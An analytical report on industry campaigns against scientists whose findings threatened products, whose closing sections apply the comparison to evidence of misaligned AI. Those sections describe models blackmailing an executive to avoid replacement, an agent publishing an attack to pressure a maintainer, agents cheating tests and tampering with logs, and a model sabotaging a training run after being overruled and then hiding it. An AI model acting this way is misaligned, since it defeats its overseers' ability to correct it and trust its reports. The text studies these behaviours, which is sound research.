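A false charge against a person may be easier to undo than a false explanation of an event, but experiments have produced conflicting results. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 437 and 517 Americans. Participants read mock social media posts about 27 invented politicians. Some politicians faced an accusation, such as bribery or sexual harassment, which a post from a reputable news source then refuted. Others faced no accusation.

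Participants rated politicians who had been accused and then cleared lower than politicians nobody had accused. The gap was about half a standard deviation right after the posts (*d* = 0.56 and 0.50). It shrank to about 0.27 within half an hour and, in the second experiment, was still 0.27 two days later. By then participants remembered the accusations better than comparable neutral posts, but they remembered the refutations no better than neutral ones. Participants who remembered both the accusation and its refutation also rated the politicians lower, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap.

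Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) got a more hopeful result in *Did he or didn't he?*. They ran three experiments with about 300 Americans each, in which participants read 27 statements about a man called John. One statement said that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' tree, depending on the experiment. For some participants, a later statement withdrew it.

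The retraction cleared John completely of cutting down the tree and undid about 80% of the damage from both the affair and dog accusations. The remaining damage was statistically significant only for the dog accusation, which had hurt him most. Combining the three experiments did not settle whether retracted accusations generally cause lasting damage. Mickelberg and colleagues think the lasting effect may be real but so small that experiments of this size often miss it.

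Participants in the John experiments had one man to think about and little else to do, while those in the politician experiments had 27 people with two posts each. News readers are probably closer to the second situation. People may also be more willing to believe the worst of a politician. Neither team accused a scientist or asked whether people believed a finding, so applying either result to the cases of Hirayama or Tyrone Hayes requires extrapolating.

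Mickelberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people dropped a false explanation once they were given another, for example that an arsonist had started a fire first blamed on careless storage. An attacked scientist might therefore do better to explain how a false charge arose than simply to deny it. But the refutations that Cohen and colleagues used did explain how each accusation arose, and the politicians' ratings still suffered.

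### What a corrected charge is worth

An accuser can gain from a false charge even after it is corrected, as an invented example shows. Suppose 600 of 1,000 readers believe a finding that a solvent damages the kidneys. The solvent's maker falsely claims that a rival paid for the study, and the number of believers falls to 450. A newspaper then publishes a full correction, which every reader sees, but it restores only half the loss. With 525 readers now believing the finding, the false charge has lastingly reduced the number of believers by 75.

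Until the correction appears, all 150 people who stopped believing the finding still doubt it. That could help the accuser more than the 75 who still doubt it afterward, if a legislature votes or a regulator decides in the meantime. If only a third of the readers see the correction, 475 will end up believing the finding, a net loss of 125. The accuser can also make another false charge. If each charge drives away a quarter of the remaining believers and each correction wins back half of those, about 459 believers are left after the second round. That is a loss of about 141 even when everyone sees both corrections, nearly as many as the 150 lost to one charge that nobody corrected.

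These results depend heavily on the assumption that a correction restores half the loss. If it restored 80%, as the retractions did for John's affair and his dog, 570 people would believe the finding after one round. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the accuser. Readers who learn that the solvent's maker lied about the study may stop believing what the company says about the solvent, which could leave it worse off than if it had kept quiet.

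The beliefs that matter most to a company may be those of regulators and jurors rather than ordinary readers, but few experiments have tested these groups. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which scientists cared much more about a researcher's methods than about who paid for the work, so experts at a regulator may be harder to sway with a charge about funding. Jurors may be easier to sway, because evidence that a judge has ruled inadmissible still tends to affect real verdicts, according to earlier research cited by Cohen and colleagues. In both settings, unlike in the laboratory, people hear a charge repeatedly over months, and the accused usually gets to answer.

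### What attacked researchers do next

The sociologist Joanna Kempner studied American researchers whose grants came under political attack. In July 2003 a Republican congressman, Patrick Toomey, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a committee staffer sent the NIH, apparently by accident, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobby group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and cancelled none.

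In 2006 Kempner sent a survey to all 162 researchers whom Toomey's amendment, a congressional hearing or the list had singled out, and 82 (51%) replied (Kempner 2008, *The Chilling Effect*). She had also interviewed 30 of the researchers.

Of those who replied, 51% said they now left "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" out of the titles and summaries of their grant applications. One said they no longer studied sex workers but "women at risk". Another 7% had reshaped studies to look less sensitive, for instance by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority preferences, and 17% had dropped a study or chosen not to renew it. Kempner writes in the abstract that a quarter eliminated entire topics, but the detailed results support only the 17%. Four respondents had changed careers, one by leaving the country and one by leaving academic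 research.

All but eight of the researchers on the list had already applied to the NIH again. Only about a third thought the controversy had hurt their own chances of funding, although more than half thought the agency had become less willing to fund research on sexual behaviour. Kempner thinks they felt safe because they were censoring themselves. Even the 10% or so who felt proud to be on the list, some of whom called it a badge of honour, censored themselves.

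The people who suffered most may have been either the most eager to reply or too frightened to. Three declined because they feared that someone would subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about taking part. Even if none of the 80 who didn't reply dropped a study, the 14 or so respondents who did would still be about 9% of everyone targeted. The survey also relies on people's memories of why they made decisions two or three years earlier, and Kempner says it can't prove that the controversy caused the changes. The attackers were politicians and religious campaigners who called the research a waste of money. The closest corporate case is the cigarette companies' campaign against Glantz's grant, which had a similar theme.

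Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues (2024) reviewed 64 articles and other sources from 2000 to 2021 on intimidation of advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food sectors. Of these, 40 dealt with tobacco, 25 with food and drink, and only 6 with alcohol. Half of the sources described public attempts to discredit researchers or campaigners, who were called names such as "prohibitionists" and "health jihadists". In 23 of those 32 sources the attackers included third parties with industry links, and in nine they included companies acting under their own names. Other sources reported legal threats, surveillance and demands for documents. Six reported physical violence or threats of it, but nobody could link any of these to a company.

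Answering complaints, lawsuits and information requests often took time and money and left people less able to do their jobs. Some co-authors took their names off papers for fear of a lawsuit, and one researcher abandoned a tobacco topic after abuse on Twitter. In a few cases the attacks also changed how decision-makers saw health campaigners. Researchers and campaigners in New Zealand won a defamation case against a consultant who had taken money from industry. He admitted that his attacks on them had been untrue and part of a deliberate campaign.

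In their review, Evans-Reeves and colleagues found that the most commonly reported response to intimidation was to fight back by exposing it, correcting false claims or suing. That probably exaggerates how often people fight back, because doing so leaves a newspaper story or a court case, while quietly changing research topic leaves no record. The review counts publications, not incidents, so it doesn't show how many researchers in these fields have faced intimidation. Tobacco dominates the review partly because the industry's internal documents are public.

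The evidence from environmental research is similar, though the attackers are often activists or members of the public. *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, an interview study in Sweden, found that expected hostility had delayed publication, and that an outcry after publication had failed to force a retraction. It also quotes a researcher who thought scientists should be happy when people deny their results, because denial means the work is relevant. Elephant in the Lab, a site about research on science, mentions a Finnish survey in which a third of respondents had experienced attacks. It also reports that Ashley Anderson, of Colorado State University, expected conflict to silence scientists online and found that it did not.

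Kempner's and Anderson's results are compatible, because a researcher can keep arguing online and still drop a project that might attract trouble, and only the argument would be visible. Universities can also be a source of this pressure. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which 4 to 11% of American university teachers said their institutions had disciplined them, or threatened to discipline them, over teaching or research.

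Hardly anyone has studied colleagues who see an attack but are not its targets, such as the OpenAI staff whom the company's dismissed researchers describe as afraid to speak. Kempner surveyed only people who had been singled out, all of whom were established enough to hold their own grants. A better test would track what such colleagues work on before and after an attack and compare them with similar researchers elsewhere. Kempner could not even use the NIH's grant database to check whether research on sexuality had declined, because the researchers had removed the words she would have searched for.

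## What the campaigns had in common, and whether they failed

In the industrial cases, from Herbert Needleman to Tyrone Hayes, seven people raised an alarm and then came under attack. The table gives the number of years from each alarm to the first large official step against the product or its maker. For secondhand smoke, the end point is instead an official report that covered the harm.

| Researcher | Charge | Who carried it | How it came to light | Years from alarm to action | The finding now | The researcher afterwards |
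|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needleman (lead) | Picked children to fit his result | Two psychologists, and a lawyer whose firm had worked for lead companies | Open hearing and press, 1992 | 6 (deep cut in petrol lead, 1985) | Upheld | Cleared of misconduct but told to correct papers |
| Hirayama (secondhand smoke) | Got his statistics wrong | Tobacco Institute advertisements | Tobacco archive | 5 (Surgeon General, 1986) | Upheld, with a smaller effect | Answered his critics in print |
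| Glantz (secondhand smoke) | Wasted public money, misreported data | Smokers' groups, paid scientists, politicians | Tobacco archive | 7 (California report covering heart disease, 1997) | Link to heart disease upheld | Kept his job and most of his grant |
| Wigand (cigarettes) | Liar and petty criminal | Detectives and a publicist | Newspaper obtained the file, 1996 | 11 (racketeering judgment, 2006) | Company papers support him | Lost his career and most of his income |
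| Singh (Vioxx) | "Anti-Vioxx" | Merck executive, by phone | Patients' lawsuits, 2005 | 4 (withdrawal, 2004) | Upheld | Lost his Merck talks |
| Buse (Avandia) | Liar who was "for sale" | Company executives, by phone | Congressional inquiry, 2007 | 11 (restrictions, 2010, since lifted) | Unsettled | Signed the company's statement |
| Hayes (atrazine) | Not credible, mentally ill | Company staff, a public relations firm, paid commentators | Water utilities' lawsuit, 2011 | No US ban after 24 | Broad claim supported, specific ones disputed | Cleared of ethics breaches, but says his funding suffered |

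Dates can't establish how long an attack delayed regulation. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that federal officials were already working on lead in petrol by 1972. Needleman's accusers complained in 1991, when the phase-out was almost complete.

In most of these cases the company kept its name off the personal accusations against the researcher, either by paying someone else to make them in public or by making them privately to the researcher's boss. Exceptions include R.J. Reynolds's letters about Glantz and Syngenta's release of Hayes's emails, but even those companies worked mostly through other people.

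Accusations of scientific misconduct also recur. Needleman and Glantz were both accused, and *Shooting the Messenger*, an article sympathetic to the accused, describes accusations against two researchers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). One was the school psychologist Nadine Lambert, who had followed 492 children for 30 years and reported that those on stimulants such as Ritalin started smoking earlier and were more likely to abuse cocaine as adults. The article also mentions a trial lawyer who sponsored a workshop promoting misconduct complaints as a way to attack unwelcome findings. Unlike a letter to a journal, a misconduct complaint obliges an institution to respond.

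### Personal attack among the other methods

Attacks on scientists are only a small part of what companies do to influence research. White and Bero's 2010 comparison covered five industries: tobacco, drugs, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic), and businesses such as mining and sandblasting, whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. They worked mostly from documents released through lawsuits and sorted the companies' methods under six headings (fund, publish, suppress, distort public discourse, set standards and disseminate), none of which is specifically about attacking people.

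White and Bero's headings may make the industries look more alike than they are. *Corporate manipulation of environmental health research* (2007), an earlier comparison of four of the same industries, applied an existing framework and started from the hypothesis that the industries had used similar strategies. Researchers who look for the same six strategies in five industries will probably find most of them.

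For *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) gathered 68 articles, books and reports, 27 of them recommended by experts. Starting with White and Bero's six headings, they went through each text line by line and added a heading whenever a method didn't fit. Across eight industries, they identified five broad strategies, which they divided into 19 narrower ones and then into 64 specific tactics.

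Legg and colleagues found one of the 19 strategies, monitoring and attacking scientists and organisations, in every industry except mining and other extraction. It accounts for four of the 64 tactics, and only two of those, attacking scientists and removing them from positions of power, are aimed at individuals. The other strategies include paying for research that is sure not to harm the company, hiding unfavourable results, and lobbying to change the rules on evidence. In one example of manipulated publication, a trial of the antipsychotic Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names.

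Companies can sometimes get a finding dismissed without mentioning the scientist. In the 1990s the tobacco industry campaigned for a rule that regulators should disregard any study that found less than a doubling of risk. Legg and colleagues put the risk ratios for secondhand smoke at about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the rule would have excluded nearly all the evidence. It would also have excluded Steven Nissen's ratio of 1.43 for Avandia. Small ratios do warrant caution, because differences in diet or income can easily produce them. But if 1,000 people in a large group would have died of heart disease anyway, a ratio of 1.3 means 300 more deaths. The industry tried to write its rule into European Union procedures and failed.

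These counts don't measure how much companies spent on each method or how much harm it did. A phone call to a head of department costs almost nothing but may silence someone. The seven campaigns also used several of the 19 strategies at once. Philip Morris's attempt to end Glantz's grant, for example, was both an attack on a scientist and a way to block independent research.

The lists also depend on what their compilers read. *The science of spin* sorted the methods of five groups into 28 tactics. Its table marks "Attack Opponents" for Syngenta and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science, but not for tobacco. The dossier on Wigand shows that the tobacco industry used this tactic too.

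Company lawyers object to treating industry research as inherently suspect. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, points out that the law often requires companies to conduct or sponsor research to test their products. That is a fair objection to any list that counts funding as manipulation, and Legg and colleagues accept that "safe" research may be methodologically sound. It applies less to the tactics in the table, such as investigating a critic's wife, which no law requires.

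### How the cases differed

Lawsuits against critics, which are public and give the critic a chance to answer, mostly failed. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, a smokers' group sued Glantz's university, and Merck's Spanish subsidiary sued a drug bulletin. All three plaintiffs lost or dropped their cases.

Private pressure had more mixed results. SmithKline Beecham quickly obtained a statement from Buse, but Merck's call to Stanford backfired when Singh's supervisor complained to the company's chief executive. The result seems to have depended a good deal on whom the company contacted.

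Companies had more power over people who worked for them or took their money. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, Singh gave paid talks, Buse was a consultant, and Hayes began on a research contract. The tobacco companies had no such power over Hirayama or Glantz, so they had to attack the research or lobby its funders.

Companies appear to have behaved much the same whether or not the scientist's finding was right. Merck and SmithKline Beecham both phoned a critic's superior, although only Merck's drug, Vioxx, has been shown to cause heart attacks.

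### The case that the campaigns failed

Five of the seven findings in the table have held up, and neither of the other two has been entirely refuted. Courts and inquiries published the companies' emails, which reflected badly on them. Merck apologised to one of the researchers whose boss it had called. The tobacco industry lost its research bodies and had to publish statements correcting what it had said about smoking. Needleman later won a Heinz Award, and University Times' *Needleman gets Heinz Award* reports that Teresa Heinz praised the "courage and dignity" with which he had fought off his critics.

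Discrediting a scientist rarely changes what is accepted as fact for good, but a company may not need it to, because it can go on selling the product while other people argue. According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Philip Morris proposed in February 1988 to set up teams of scientists around the world to work on secondhand smoke and "keep the controversy alive". Since the company didn't need to win the controversy, the better measure of success is how much time a campaign gained.

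The best-documented delay concerns the Environmental Protection Agency's report on secondhand smoke. Philip Morris called its plan "sand in the gears", and Landman and Glantz (2009) say the plan delayed the report by two and a half years, until December 1992. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, so a company can slow it down by sending many of them. Bero says that some of the industry's criticisms were valid and improved the report, but that their volume probably delayed it. The industry then challenged the report in court on procedural grounds and won in 1998.

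In a later example, the agency was about to report in 2010 that, of every 10,000 women exposed daily to the legal limit of arsenic in drinking water, 73 would eventually get lung or bladder cancer. The Center for Public Integrity's *Meet the ‘rented white coats’ who defend toxic chemicals* (2016) describes how Gradient, a consulting firm that often works for industry, objected that the agency had left out the latest research. The research was missing mostly because a White House office had taken so long to approve the report. Members of Congress pressed the agency to start again, and it indefinitely postponed a ban on most arsenic pesticides, which it had planned for the end of 2013.

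Neither delay depended mainly on personal attacks, and in the seven cases it is hard to find a regulatory delay that such attacks clearly caused. For atrazine, research funded by Syngenta seems to have influenced the regulator more than the attacks on Hayes did. Personal attacks probably helped keep some products on sale, but funding, lobbying and procedural objections may have done more.

The companies paid little in fines or settlements for attacking the scientists. Their large settlements were for other things, such as patients' injuries and the cost of cleaning water. No executive in these cases is known to have paid a fine over the treatment of a scientist.

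A company can lose the argument and still profit from the campaign. Suppose a product earns $200 million a year and a campaign costing $5 million keeps it on sale for two extra years. If the campaign later becomes public and the company pays $100 million, it has still gained $295 million. A company that expected this outcome wouldn't be deterred by the risk of its emails becoming public years later.

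### The campaigns nobody found

The seven cases are also a poor sample, because failed campaigns are probably more likely to come to light. A failed campaign leaves an angry scientist, a product that people now know is harmful, and injured customers with lawyers. A successful one leaves a finding that people doubt and a researcher who has moved on to something else. If 80 of 100 campaigns succeeded, and only 5% of the successes but half of the failures came to light, we would know of 4 successes and 10 failures.

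| Outcome | Campaigns | Share exposed | Campaigns the public knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Failed | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| All | 100 | 14% | 14 |

If 20% of campaigns failed and failures were ten times as likely as successes to come to light, the public would see ten failures for every four successes and conclude that 71% of campaigns fail. In general, the odds of failure among known campaigns are the true odds multiplied by how many times as likely failures are to come to light as successes. Here the true odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplying by ten gives 2.5, or ten to four.

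Five of the seven findings in the table survived, which is also 71%. If a campaign fails whenever the finding survives, the real failure rate could be 71% or 20%, and we can't determine which from these seven cases. The exposure rates are invented, since nobody can count campaigns that never came to light.

Exposure is probably uneven, though. Legg and colleagues found all 19 strategies in the tobacco industry, 18 in chemicals and 16 in drugs, all industries whose files lawsuits have opened. They found only 10 in gambling, where researchers have few such files. They warn that a blank in their table doesn't mean an industry never used the strategy.

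The same bias affects which scientists look right. People sue when a product has hurt them, so discovery mostly opens the files of companies whose products did harm. A company that smeared a researcher over a false alarm would probably never face such a lawsuit, and its emails would stay private. The five findings that held up therefore can't show that a scientist under attack is usually right.

Buse's case shows how easily a campaign can stay hidden. For eight years, hardly anyone outside the company and his university knew about the threats, until Nissen's paper drew Congress's attention to Avandia. If Nissen had studied a different drug, the table might not include Buse's case.

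Needleman wrote in 2008 that public attacks and misconduct charges had "increasingly become the norm" for toxicologists. He was well placed to notice them, but he gave no count. The tobacco archive is probably the best place to get one, because the settlements opened files on both successful and failed campaigns. A historian could list every scientist whom a company memo proposed to discredit, whether or not the company followed through, and then find out what happened to them and their research. The list would cover only one industry.

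### What protected the scientists who recovered

The evidence that an employer's support helped scientists withstand these campaigns comes from three cases. The University of California defended Glantz in court, its Berkeley campus found that Hayes had broken no ethics rules, and Singh's supervisor at Stanford took his side against Merck. Wigand had no employer to defend him and lost the most. Needleman is a partial exception. His university investigated him and refused his requests until he sued, but his faculty colleagues backed him and he kept his post. Universities may also be more willing to defend researchers whose work is strong, so the strength of the work may partly explain why these scientists withstood the campaigns.

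Data that other people could reanalyse helped in two of the seven cases. Joel Schwartz reanalysed Needleman's data with the missing children included, and a recalculation from Hirayama's published figures answered Nathan Mantel's criticism. A third example comes from air pollution. Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 people in six American cities and found that those breathing the dirtiest air died about two years earlier than those breathing the cleanest. When the government used the study to justify new limits in 1997, industry attacked it, and the researchers agreed to give their data to the Health Effects Institute, which both car makers and the government fund. After three years the institute confirmed the result.

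Douglas Dockery, one of the Harvard researchers, told the Center for Public Integrity that he then "thought the issue was settled". Gradient has since published 37 articles on air pollution with money from industry groups and companies. Reanalysis can show that a finding is sound, but it can't make paid critics stop. It also does more to protect the finding than the scientist. Regulators complained that they hadn't seen all of Hayes's raw data. He kept his job, but his most striking results remain in dispute.

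A public hearing protected a scientist in only one case, Needleman's. His university broke with its usual policy to hold one, and his accusers had to answer questions in front of reporters. Singh and Buse testified to Congress years after they were pressured, which helped set the record straight but didn't protect them at the time. The Environmental Protection Agency removed Deborah Rice from a review panel at a trade group's request, and she never got a hearing. An open hearing could also go badly for a scientist with weak data, so it is hard to recommend one to everyone based on Needleman's case.

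The compelled release of documents is the protection with the widest support, since it exposed the treatment of Hirayama, Glantz, Singh, Buse and Hayes, but it was also the slowest. The main documents about Singh came out about five years after Merck called his boss. Those about Buse took eight years to come out, and those about Hirayama took more than 17. The file on Wigand reached the *Wall Street Journal* while the company was still promoting it, but somebody had to hand it over, and he had already lost his job.

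## How evidence of misaligned AI could be dismissed

Unlike lead, cigarettes or weedkiller, an AI system can write about what it is doing, and what it writes becomes part of the evidence about it. A warning that a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, can come from the developer's staff, from an outside evaluator such as METR, or from the record of what the model did and wrote, which may include an admission.

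The developer's staff are easy to discredit because their employer holds most of the evidence about their conduct. In October 2026, OpenAI cast doubt on three dismissed safety researchers by alleging a "breach of trust" that it did not describe. The charge may be true. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, thinks the stated reasons looked like pretexts, but he also mentions a newspaper report that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. An employer can also keep staff from speaking at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing the danger in public, mainly through workplace culture.

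Commentators have attacked METR over its donors and its politics. A developer has an easier option, because it decides what an evaluator sees and can choose not to invite a critical one back. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* report published in The Indian Express, quotes a footnote in which METR's investigators say that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Evaluators might soften their wording to keep their access, but that is an inference, and nobody has shown that METR did so.

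A record of a model's behavior is the easiest evidence to dismiss, because a critic can call the test contrived without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and sometimes the critic is right.

### The blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that handled email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was dropping that aim and would replace Alex the same day with a system with different goals. Other emails showed that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair to threaten him, though nothing in its instructions called for this.

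Each model ran 100 times on each version of the story. One version kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, and a control version removed both.

| Model | Blackmail with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail with replacement only | Blackmail with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
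| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |

The blackmail disappeared in the control version, so the threat and the conflict must have caused it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

The researchers themselves listed most of the reasons to call the tests contrived. They had written the emails so that honest persuasion looked hopeless and the chief executive was out of reach. They had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The story also put the affair next to the shutdown, which may have prompted the models to use it. The researchers reported no such behaviour in real use, and they published their code.

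David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, attacked the study on television in 2026. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a "headline-grabbing result". Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, had volunteered much the same fact when the study came out. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, a forum thread, quotes him as saying he had iterated "hundreds of prompts".

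The number of attempts undermines only part of the finding. Trying many prompts can produce flukes, but if a model resorted to blackmail 1% of the time whatever the wording, the worst of 200 batches of 100 runs would probably contain four or five cases of blackmail, not 96. The rate is therefore real for that prompt, and the same prompt worked on models that the researchers had not tuned it for. The search doesn't measure how often such a situation would arise in ordinary use, and Anthropic said that it did not expect this to be common.

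Another objection is that the models recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. The researchers tested this by asking Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it called the situation real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it had called real and 6.5% of those it had called a test. If it had been playing along, the higher rate would be expected in the runs it called a test. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and Anthropic said it could not be sure of the interpretation.

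Sacks also said that after a year nobody had seen this behaviour "in the wild". Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had searched users' posts on X for related behaviour. According to Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026), they found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, including agents that lied about finishing work or made up data. People post striking failures much more often than routine successes, so the count is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Most of the published examples are also much milder than blackmail.

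*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Readers can't tell from the article alone how far the person running the agent had steered it.

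In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A wish for favourable rules could explain why a company would publish an alarming result about its own product, but not why GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1 responded as they did. Anyone with the code and access to those models could check their responses.

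In May 2026 Anthropic said it had fixed the blackmail behaviour, according to Rogelberg (2026). Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced it to stories about evil AI on the internet, which the models learn from. This partly supports the critics who thought the models were acting out a familiar plot. The explanation is not very reassuring, because an agent imitating a villain can still send a real threat if it has access to an email account.

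### A rebuttal from a government institute

The best criticism of this research came in July 2025 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of scheming, which it defines as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs.

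Summerfield and colleagues objected that studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, rest on a vague theory of what scheming is, and describe the results in exaggerated language. One of their examples is a famous story from 2023, in which GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Retellings usually left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model. In another example, researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did, so the study could not rule out that the models were just following instructions.

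They also proposed a way to check whether a menacing story caused a model's behavior. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see whether it wavers. If it wavers as much over desserts as over being shut down, the shutdown result may only show that models handle conflicting instructions badly.

The critics fairly objected that the blackmail scenario left the models no other way to meet the goal, so the study revealed little about what the models would do in a less contrived situation. Their complaint about missing control conditions fits the study less well, because it had a control version in which no model resorted to blackmail. They did not claim that every criticism applied to every paper, and they praised another Anthropic study for its controls.

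Summerfield and colleagues also wrote that most of the researchers were sincerely worried about AI, and that a "tight-knit community" of worried people may over-interpret what it sees. Parker Thayer and others made a similar point about Jacob Coxon's friends in September 2026, but Summerfield and colleagues signed their paper, named the studies they had in mind, and treated possible bias as a reason for better experiments. They also said they were criticising the work "precisely because we think these risks should be taken seriously".

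Some of the later research looks better by the critics' standards. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), the study of posts on X, accepts several of the same criticisms and offers real incidents as a partial answer. Lynch and colleagues published all their transcripts, reported how often each behaviour occurred, and warned that 20 runs are too few to rank models. One of them works at the institute that published the chimp paper. It is unclear whether the criticism caused these improvements.

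### The argument over "rogue" agents

Critics of the reporting on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face objected to how it was described, since OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company and nobody could call the scenario made up. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argued that the word lets companies avoid responsibility. He cited later incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian and American government databases, and he thought that nothing had restricted them from doing so. Bolt (2026), in Townhall's *AI Experts Say That the ‘Rogue AI’ Scare Was Overblown*, sided with Sacks and said that big AI companies benefit from regulation.

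Higgins wants the company to take more of the blame, while Bolt suspects that the companies are exaggerating. The record of the Hugging Face attack partly supports Higgins, because OpenAI's researchers had accidentally given the agents impossible tasks. But dropping the word "rogue" would not change what the agents did. They were supposed to stay inside sealed test environments and work separately. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, reports that they found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days working together to fool the scoring system, and tried to tamper with logs (Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

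Mowshowitz disputes the charge that all this is marketing. He argues that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their staff from talking about it, and worried employees would not feel they had to resign to speak. The argument is reasonable, though a company could want to control an alarming message and still profit from it.

### When the witness is the model

The 2026 tests by Lynch and colleagues include a clear admission by a model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company whose team planned to remove some of a model's internal features during training. The agent had objected, but the team had overruled it. It then replaced the file that specified what to remove with a file of zeros, so the training run finished normally but removed nothing, and it reported success. It admitted this only when the fictional project leader asked specific questions about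 the run, writing that it "actively hid my actions to avoid detection".

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. With so few runs, its true concealment rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 concealed anything, in one of 20 runs.

Google could fairly raise several objections. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, a competitor. The team developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, classified the results, and in 12 of the 20 runs Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The authors disclosed all of these facts, and anyone at Google can read the transcripts and check the classifications.

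The comparison with Herbert Needleman fails when the evidence is a model's own admission. A laboratory that distrusted Needleman could measure the lead in the same tooth again and get the same answer, whatever his character. An admission is useful evidence only if the model tends to admit to things it has done and not to things it hasn't. Models make things up, so doubting a model's confession for that reason is relevant scrutiny, unlike doubting a scientist because of his divorce.

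Suppose a model sabotages 10 of 100 training runs. When asked, it admits to 8 of those 10 but also falsely confesses to 9 of the 90 runs it left alone, so only 8 of its 17 confessions are true. If it had falsely confessed only once, 8 of 9 would be true. Researchers could estimate how often a model confesses truly and falsely by recording which runs it had sabotaged and then questioning it about all of them.

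Gemini admitted that it had put zeros in a file, which anyone can check by opening the file. But no file can confirm its other admission, that it had put its own judgment of the experiment above its instructions. Similarly, company papers could confirm only some of Jeffrey Wigand's accusations against Brown & Williamson.

A model also has no employer, union or court to defend it, whereas Stanton Glantz had his university. A developer that dislikes what its model says can retrain or retire it without telling anyone. Whether or not the model has interests of its own, this could remove evidence of misalignment. The lead companies had no such control over the children's teeth that showed lead exposure. A responsible developer would also retrain a misaligned model, as Anthropic did in response to the blackmail, and outsiders might not be able to tell the difference. No developer is known to have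 retrained a model to hide evidence, so the danger is inferred from developers' control over their models.

In other ways, evidence from a model is easier to check than most of the evidence in the industrial cases. Repeating Tyrone Hayes's last frog experiment could take three years. Repeating Anthropic's blackmail test requires its published code, some money and access to the same version of the model, so it is possible only while the developer keeps that version available. Logs are useful too, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with them.

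### Developers that published evidence against themselves

AI companies have also acted on evidence that their own models were unsafe. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in the company's own tests. OpenAI could have kept those results private and released the model anyway. GlaxoSmithKline did something close to that with Avandia when it publicly attacked an analysis that agreed with its own.

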